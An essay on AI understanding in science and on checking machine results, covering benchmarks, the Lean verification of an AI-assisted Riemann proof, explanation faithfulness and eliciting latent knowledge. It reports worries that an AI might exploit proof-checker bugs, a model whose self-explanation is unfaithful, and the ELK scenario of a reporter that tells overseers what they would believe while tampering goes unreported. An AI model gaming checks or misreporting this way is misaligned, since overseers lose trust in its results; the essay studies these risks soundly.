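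Someone who accepts Barman and colleagues' behavioural account can reject the requirement of responsibility. Suppose two chemists answer every question about catalysts equally well, but one studied for ten years and the other gained the ability from a brain operation. The one who studied deserves more credit, but a student with a question has no reason to prefer her. Effort seems to explain how a person came to understand, without being part of the understanding. Stuart partly concedes this for easy cases, allowing that an adult who learns a new road sign without effort may have a "deviant" kind of understanding, but doubts that such cases matter much in science.

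Stuart keeps the requirement because calculators and telescopes, whose abilities far exceed those of people, might otherwise count as understanding things. But the behavioural account can exclude them without reference to praise, because a calculator can give the right sum but can't answer any questions about why it is right.

The claim that algorithms lack awareness and control is also open to dispute. Stuart acknowledges that it is controversial and relies on what most philosophers of AI think instead of defending it at length. AlphaFold fits the claim well because it only outputs structures. In Epoch AI's test, however, Claude Fable 5 wrote down why it was repeating its training runs. AlphaFold cannot describe an action and its purpose in this way, but whether doing so shows awareness depends on what awareness is.

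### Inner grasp and consciousness

A more radical denial holds that no behaviour, however varied, is enough for understanding. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. His answers read like those of a native speaker. Searle's premises are that the man understands no Chinese and that he has everything a computer gets from running a program. If both are true, running a program is not enough for understanding.

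Many critics reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still understand no Chinese. Barman and colleagues' reasoning suggests a different response. If the room could explain why a new alloy resists rust, and could correctly say what would happen if the metallurgist added more chromium, it would be doing everything that people rely on to recognise understanding in a colleague. Searle could agree that the metallurgist should consult the room and still deny that it understands, but the metallurgist would have no way to test that remaining disagreement.

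Other philosophers hold that understanding requires consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) alludes to philosophers' zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. It sets out a functional definition, on which understanding can be inferred from performance on specific tasks, so a zombie would understand. Someone who rejects this may say that understanding includes a feeling of things falling into place. Barman and colleagues reply that this feeling is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. People often feel that they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Stuart considers a highly skilled scientist who believes, because of systematic bias, that she lacks skill. She may lack the feeling, but she still understands her field.

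The reply is weaker against the view that understanding requires some conscious experience, though not this particular feeling. Human examples cannot settle whether this view is right, because every person who understands anything is also conscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so anyone who holds this view has to leave open whether machines can understand.

### Potemkin understanding

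The behavioural account is easier to test, because it implies that a machine that understands a concept should be able to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by arguing that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can expose the mistake.

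Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to everything the interpreter counts as valid and 0 to everything else, and they call the correct interpretation f*. A **keystone** is a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation a human could have that agrees with f* on S is f*. A well-designed exam contains a keystone. But if a machine can have interpretations that no human would have, it may agree with f* on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades.

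"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example of it and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme that fitted it, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

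These results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that the seven models tested, all now long out of date, could use a concept. The contrast with people is less clear. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as good evidence that a person understands a concept, but Newman's novice can recite the explanation of the rainbow without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection and show that requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition improved the models' later performance only modestly. To show that the tasks were not simply too hard, they rely on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make.

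### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that measures whether models are right every time. Most people find its questions easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The five best of 18 models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family as passed only if the model is right on all sixteen attempts, four at each version. The same five models averaged 86% on that score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

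Scores are bound to fall somewhat when one mistake in sixteen answers fails a whole family. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. The best models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Among the top twelve models, most families that failed did so in only one of their four versions.

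This is good evidence that a correct answer to one version does not guarantee a correct answer to the next, but weaker evidence that the models fail to understand. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting keys that overlap on a ring, and such errors don't show a lack of understanding any more than poor eyesight does in a physicist. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, without calculators or other tools, but Kelly and colleagues had already removed every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve. Nobody has measured how many families people would get right all sixteen times.

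In 8% of the wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the writers had changed its key condition. A system that understood why the textbook solution works should notice that it no longer does. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but did well on counting objects, where the models were weak. This difference supports the premise that Mancoridis and colleagues needed, that machines do not make the same mistakes as people.

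### Reasoning in an invented physics

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested something closer to scientific understanding. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received 10 to 12 observations, in everyday language, from a world with different physics. One world has force proportional to velocity (F = mv) instead of acceleration, another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, has invented laws in four domains. Each model had to work out the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and look for errors in its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, so the model could use only what it had written down. The models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs in each of the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, and in none of 15 in Decay World.

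In Decay World the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to the relations of real physics. Krenn's phrase "without exact computation" can therefore be applied to AI by judging the qualitative consequences separately from the exact ones. Judged by direction alone, the models come close to meeting the application condition. But there are few possible directions, so some correct answers could be guesses, and the reversions to real physics suggest that the models were not consistently reasoning from the new theory. When a run contained an error, the models' review of their own work wrongly reported none at least two-thirds of the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

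### Why explaining and applying can come apart

A language model can fail to apply what it has learned for a narrow reason. A model that has learned in training that A is B often cannot answer a question that requires knowing that B is A. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model reverses such facts without difficulty when they are in the text it is given. The model can therefore handle the relation, and the problem lies in how training stores facts. Success can also be misleading evidence of understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of understanding arguments by exploiting accidental correlations in the data.

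Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer a general explanation by comparing a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to return a single verdict. Research on the internal workings of language models has similarly found many mechanisms running in parallel, some more reliable than others. The mechanisms that produce a good definition may differ from those that produce an example. A model can therefore reach a right answer through shortcuts, or give a wrong one because other mechanisms overrode a sound procedure. Kelly and colleagues report a pattern that fits this description. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text tasks, nearly all by small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote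 down a different answer.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to decide when to trust a model. A doctor with an unusual case learns little from a model's score of 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, because the model could have used shortcuts to get it. She could check the model's record on similar cases, but to know which cases are similar, she would need to know what causes the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. A scientist with a new result has the same problem. Queloz and Beckmann therefore argue that understanding depends on what happens inside the model, which must have sound mechanisms that reliably activate when they should and control the output.

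Defenders of the behavioural account can answer that people trusted each other's understanding long before anyone could look inside a brain. They can also vary the questions, for instance by changing a riddle's key condition to see whether the answer changes with it. But a short exam is enough for people only because they tend to make the same mistakes. Examiners need to ask a machine many more questions, including some that no human student would get wrong.

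## Checking that a machine's result is correct

Scientists do not need to settle whether a machine understands a result before they use it, because they can often check the result itself. Checking a result may take far less work than finding it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. The obvious method is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until one goes in exactly, which happens on the 23rd try, with 83. But anyone who is told that the answer is 83 times 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a machine or a guess.

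The gap between the work of multiplying and the work of factoring widens as the numbers grow. Doubling the number of digits makes long multiplication about four times as much work, but it squares the range of divisors to try, from about 10,000 for an eight-digit number to about 100 million for a sixteen-digit one. Better methods narrow the gap. For example, someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it as (90 − 7)(90 + 7) without doing any division.

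Some answers are much harder to check. If a machine reports that 8053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply, and a person who distrusts the machine may end up doing 24 divisions herself. A claim about infinitely many numbers is harder still, since no calculation can go through all of them. But a formal proof of such a claim has a finite number of steps, and a program can check each one.

### A check that explains nothing

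A colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her. A man tells her that one is red and the other green. To test him, she puts the balls behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. He has to say whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same, he can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. If they repeat the test, his chance of guessing right every time in k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds. If he gets all 20 right, she can be almost certain that the balls differ, but she never learns what the difference is. Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof.

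The rounds show that the man can tell the balls apart, but she has only his word that he does it by colour. He would do just as well if one ball had a tiny scratch that she had overlooked. A video of the test would not convince anyone else, because the two of them could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A formal proof is better in this respect, since anyone can rerun the check. But it too establishes only the exact statement that the program checked, which may differ from the one people care about.

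### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976, mathematicians had to decide what to do with a proof that nobody could read. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of regions, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours working through them.

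The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be **surveyable**, meaning that mathematicians can look through it and confirm it for themselves. Nobody could do this for the computer's part. He argued that accepting the theorem meant relying on something like an experiment and changing the meaning of "proof". Paul Teller replied that people need a proof to be surveyable so that they can check it, but that surveyability is not part of what makes an argument a proof. If Teller is right, a better way of checking can replace surveying.

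Proof assistants offered a way to check a machine's result. The first, Automath, dates from 1967 (Hariharan, 2026, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*). But formalising a hard proof took so much work that the four-colour theorem was not formally proved until 2005 (MadMode, *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*). That proof let people rely on a small general checker, which had been tested on many other theorems, instead of a program written for this one.

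The Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians were willing to do the work of writing a formal proof. It states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with long computer calculations. Twelve referees studied it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

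An argument can be too complex for a person to take in even without computer calculation. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, finished a proof so intricate that he was not sure it was right. He asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether the proof could be checked with the software Lean, which later confirmed it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

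The largest case so far concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard smooth formula estimates about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error at one million cannot exceed about 550, and it gives a similar limit for every larger number. The hypothesis itself concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

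Mathematicians extend this function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at every negative even number. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part ½, so they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis. All of those results now hold unconditionally.

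On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains no explanatory comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

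The same day brought a proof of the older kind, which Torres (2026) describes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, without using AI, set out to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models. Alpöge's far longer proof needed no such reader. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after one day. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) They applied four criteria that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

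1. **The formal statement is correct.** This rules out a valid proof of the wrong theorem.
2. **The code compiles.** This rules out code that has errors or missing files, or that works only on its author's machine.
3. **The code proves that statement.** This rules out a proof of a lookalike, whose terms the code has redefined.
4. **The proof is valid.** This rules out a false proof that gets through because of a bug in the checker.

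### Why people still have to read the statement

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one sentence, which says that a complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 must have real part ½, provided that s is neither 1 nor a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes these two conditions one at a time to see what each is for. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. If this arbitrary value had been 0, a statement without the condition that s is not 1 would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll put the statement into Mathlib, as they report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first version lacked the condition that s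 is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous when it makes the statement too easy to prove than when it makes the statement false, because a false statement has no valid proof. Buzzard's post gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. For a statement that is too easy, suppose Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis had also required the real part of s to be greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that the zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true simply because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a short proof. A program can compare one formal statement with another, but it can't compare either with what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". According to Lean's language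 reference, the value of a successful check therefore depends on the formal statement matching its intended meaning.

The Riemann hypothesis was a fortunate case because its statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. Experts in both Lean and number theory had also vetted it. Artificial Wasteland estimates that a reader of the release has to examine about twenty lines of text, although these depend on definitions deeper in the library.

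Other theorems take much more work to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a badly garbled version would probably be false. In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did.

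Alpöge's release also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. The statements of the generalised one come from the release itself, so fewer people had read them before. In two of these statements, changing a single symbol, from "greater than 0" to "at least 0", would include zeros with real part 0 and make the statement false.

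### Checking the code and the checkers

Few people have a computer that can compile the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the afternoon of the release.

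Lean code can compile even if a proof is incomplete, because an author can write "sorry" where a proof should go and get only a warning. Any such gap appears in the list of axioms the theorem depends on. Sutherland's list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

A dishonest or confused author could also change what the words mean. Somewhere in its 17 million lines, the code might define a "zeta function" that always equals 1, which has no zeros and so makes the "Riemann hypothesis" trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves and found that they match exactly.

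All this still relies on Lean's **kernel**, the small program that checks every proof. Until 2026 people had found very few serious bugs in it. Then AI models became good at finding them, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*, and some people began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked to. But people found a number of bugs in the kernel and in other checkers.

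One remedy is to run several checkers by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove that a checker works. Con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language. The translation, con-ron, also accepted the proof, so an error would now require similar bugs in two unrelated compilers.

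Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, so it helped build a program that then checked its own work. This would be a serious weakness if no other checker had been available. But Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and two older checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, independently accepted the Riemann proof. Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, but he published the logs, and other people got the same results.

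Nanoda checked the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes. By Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude had worked on the argument for about six weeks, and other mathematicians had failed to find one in 167 years. As with 8051, checking the result took much less time than finding it, but the difference here was far larger.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The proof comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact edition after a five-hour run.

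Someone reading ten lines a minute, forty hours a week, would need about fourteen years to finish the original code but only about three months to finish the readable edition. A determined expert could therefore survey the proof, as Tymoczko required, in the literal sense of reading every line. She might still finish without knowing why the theorem is true.

Part of the plan is already clear. Maier traces the argument to a method of Sergei Stepanov's for counting the solutions of certain equations, which builds a polynomial of low degree that vanishes many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes five times over at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. This works in number systems with finitely many elements, but for ordinary whole numbers, "vanishing many times over" has no obvious meaning. The decisive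 idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines how the rest follows. The chain of theta lifts, together with much other machinery, gives an upper limit of roughly √x on certain sums over the primes up to x. A zero with real part 0.6 would make such a sum swing by about x to the power 0.6. When x is 10²⁰, that is a hundred times √x, so the limit excludes the zero. Zeros away from the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so excluding every zero to the right also excludes every zero to the left. Lean has separately checked the step from the limit to the hypothesis, with the limit as an assumption. This step uses well-understood methods, and the difficult part is proving the limit.

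Rubinstein's guide to the proof stops at the same place. He wrote the 265-page draft, dated 22 November, with the help of three AI systems for readers who know classical number theory. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two further estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but it proves none of them outright and works through only the simplest case in full. The guide therefore leaves the main inequality unproved, although the Lean proof depends on no unproved assumption.

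Lean's check of the code does not cover a written proof. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two do not correspond. The theorem is proved either way, but readers of the written proof cannot rely on Lean to have checked its argument.

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results, meaning that the community had absorbed it least into what it understands. Two days later, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. One obstacle is its breadth. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used an automatic analysis that spread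 the proof's steps over the equivalent of 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, more than any of the four other formal proofs on the map. The number is rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting relied on file names and the names of results. Still, few number theorists are expert in everything the proof uses.

Progress since then has been quick by the subject's standards. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne, a number theorist, lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge on 1 December. By early December, experts had an outline, a much shorter formal proof and a partial guide, but apparently no complete account written for people. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is close to being "solved" once machines can supply such proofs.

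### Checks outside mathematics

A few questions about the world have answers that are almost as easy to check as a factorisation. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out the origin of the "seeds", the starting numbers from which designers generated the elliptic curves in widely used US cryptographic standards. The US National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard from 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor. Earlier searchers had followed an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Claude found in less than half an hour that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

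Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong account of its origin would have about a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of producing it, the same as a cheat's chance of surviving 160 rounds with the two balls. The match does not completely rule out a backdoor, because somebody could have tried many starting times and kept one that led to a weak curve. But a clock that counts seconds has only about 31.5 million settings in a year, so this would have worked only if weak curves were fairly common. Unlike the two-ball test, this check also confirms an explanation, because the claim was about how the seeds were made.

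Most scientific results can't be checked by matching a 160-bit number. If an AI system designs an aircraft wing and reports from its own simulation that the wing reduces drag by 5%, engineers can write a second simulation that shares no code with the first. This will expose programming errors and any flaw in the first simulator that the system exploited. But both programs may share a false assumption. If neither allows for the wing bending in flight, they will agree on a wrong answer, and only a wind tunnel or a test flight will reveal the error.

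Replication, in which someone else repeats the experiment, is especially valuable when a machine can test many ideas. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with experiments that detect a true effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. It will report about 8 true effects and 50 false ones, so about 14% of its discoveries are real. If another laboratory repeats all of those experiments, about 6 of the true effects and 2 or 3 of the false ones will appear again, and the share that is real rises to about 72%. A second replication raises it to about 98%. The calculation assumes that each round is independent, which isn't always the case. For example, two laboratories that buy the same contaminated chemical may both see the same false effect.

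Replication is also slow and expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. When it reported its results in 2021, after eight years, it had completed 50 of the experiments. None of the original papers described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat them without further information, and some authors did not help. An AI system that records every step it takes could remove that obstacle, but someone would still have to pay for the cells, the animals and the months of work.

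Another way to check a theory is to test its predictions about something that played no part in its construction. Asaph Hall's adjustment to Newton's law of gravity matched the orbit of Mercury because he had chosen the exponent to match it. But the same exponent also implied a motion for the Moon that Ernest Brown's more accurate calculations showed to be wrong in 1903. General relativity also gave the right orbit for Mercury, and it predicted that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and their results favoured Einstein's prediction.

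Biologists have tested AlphaFold in this way. A regular competition called CASP gives prediction programs the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published, so no program can have seen the answers. The competition provides strong evidence of how reliable AlphaFold is in general, but it does not check each prediction. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and experimenters have determined only a few hundred thousand. For a protein unlike any of those, a biologist has AlphaFold's own confidence estimate but no independent measurement to check the prediction against.

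Scientists cannot yet check some results directly. They will have to wait decades to compare a forecast of sea level in 2100 with the measured level, although they can test the model behind the forecast against past changes.

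## Checking that a machine's explanation is true

A result can pass every check even when its explanation is wrong. For centuries European doctors blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, and they correctly predicted that draining a marsh would make the disease rarer. Draining works because the mosquitoes that spread the parasite breed in standing water. If an AI system had recommended the draining and blamed the air, the fall in malaria would have confirmed its advice without exposing the mistake. The mistake would have mattered once somebody used the explanation to make a new decision, such as whether to buy incense or a mosquito net.

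A machine's explanation can also be wrong about how the machine reached its answer. An explanation that gets this right is called **faithful**, even if what it says about the world is false.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which a faithful explanation was false. A program trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Anyone could read the rule, and "lower risk because she has asthma" accurately reported how the program assessed a patient. But asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them.

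An explanation can also be true of an answer but unfaithful to how the machine reached it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked a Claude model how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is a good explanation of why the sum is 95. Inside the model, however, one group of mechanisms had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. A child learning arithmetic can rely on Claude's account, but it would mislead an engineer trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

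### Evidence that links a model to the world

A scientist who only wants to learn about the world may not need a faithful explanation. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when a model fails to help people understand something, the problem is **link uncertainty** rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent.

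Sullivan starts with a model simple enough to run by hand. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind, repeating this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, although each coin would have stayed put with only 30% of its neighbours like itself. This showed that mild preferences alone could produce segregation. To find out whether they do so in real cities, people needed evidence about how residents choose where to live, which studying the coins more closely would not have supplied. Limited evidence came only years later.

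Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so having had a test does little to predict who will get the disease. This suggests that the network was tracking doctors' decisions as well as patients' illnesses.

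The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given one gay man and one straight man, it identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. But the network had also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which those hormones do not explain. All three networks are black boxes, and Sullivan concludes that they offer very different amounts of understanding because the evidence connecting each one to what it models differs.

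The main reply is that Schelling knew the rule his coins followed because he had written it. Buijsman and Durán point out that his explanation depends on this knowledge, which is hard to get from a neural network. If nobody knows which patterns a network uses, it is unclear what the evidence should be about. They also report an objection to Sullivan's claim that Deep Patient explains how one model can predict many diseases. The objection is that this is a fact about prediction, which someone could know without understanding anything about schizophrenia. In 2024 Buijsman and Durán found no causal explanation that scientists had clearly obtained from a machine learning model.

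The two problems are hard to separate, as one of Sullivan's own examples shows. A network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs was relying on the snow behind the wolves. A saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer, can reveal such a fault, so information about the model can show that its link to the world is bad. The researchers could have found the same fault without looking inside the network, by testing it on a picture of a wolf on grass, but only if they had suspected that the snow mattered. Opacity therefore makes it harder to know what to test, although establishing the link is still possible.

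Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives transparency more weight. It argues that the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence scientists need from outside the model and the more they need to know about its inferences.

### Testing an explanation against the world

The most useful predictions for testing an explanation are those its rivals don't share. Suppose someone thinks two explanations are equally likely. If both make an observation 95% likely, seeing it leaves the odds unchanged. If one makes it 90% likely and the other 10%, seeing it makes the first explanation nine times as likely as the second. A fall in malaria after a marsh is drained doesn't help decide whether bad air or mosquitoes cause the disease, since both theories predict it.

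In 1900 two doctors, Luigi Sambon and George Low, tested whether night air or mosquitoes caused malaria. They spent the malaria season in marshland near Rome, in a hut that let in the night air but kept out mosquitoes. If night air caused malaria, they should have caught it like their neighbours, but they stayed healthy.

Scientists can also intervene by changing the supposed cause and watching what happens. In the same year, mosquitoes that had fed on malaria patients in Rome bit a volunteer in London, far from any Italian marsh, and he developed malaria. An intervention can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. For example, doctors could have tested the program's rule about asthma by comparing asthmatic and other patients who received the same care.

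Machine learning models often fail when conditions change. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that accurately imitated part of a climate model but could not handle temperatures beyond those in its training data, which included sea-surface warming of up to 4 kelvin. According to one philosopher, the network had learned correlations without representing convection, the rising and sinking of air that produces them. An explanation extracted from that network might have fitted all the existing data but been useless for a hotter climate.

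People can also test an explanation by using it without the machine, as Krenn's group did with the principle behind one of Theseus's quantum experiments. Success shows that the people grasp the explanation and that it holds in the new cases. A comparison group makes the test more convincing. If chemists who have read an AI system's explanation choose good catalysts no more often than equally skilled chemists who have not, they have learned nothing from it that they can use. Success does not prove that the explanation is true everywhere, because a false theory such as Newton's can also be useful.

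### Eliciting latent knowledge

These tests can take years. It would be much quicker to ask the system, which may already contain information that would show its explanation to be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why asking may not work. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that uses these predictions to choose actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has happened. The model must contain information about the tampering to predict the pictures, and the problem is to train it to report that information to people.

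A laboratory could face the same problem. Suppose biologists are looking for a drug that blocks an enzyme. The active enzyme releases a glowing dye, so a dim sample suggests that a compound has blocked it. But some compounds simply absorb the dye's light. An AI system that accurately predicts how bright each sample will be has probably learned to keep track of both effects. The biologists now train a second part of the system, the **reporter**, to answer the question "Does this compound block the enzyme?", and reward it for giving the answers they would give. Two quite different reporters could result:

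| What the compound does | Sample | A reporter that translates what the system knows | A reporter that predicts what biologists would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme | Dim | Yes | Yes |
| Has no effect | Bright | No | No |
| Absorbs the light | Dim | No | Yes |

Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter a **direct translator** and the second a **human simulator**. Both get perfect scores on compounds of the first two kinds. If the training also includes compounds that absorb light, and the biologists have not noticed the problem, it penalizes the direct translator for answering truthfully.

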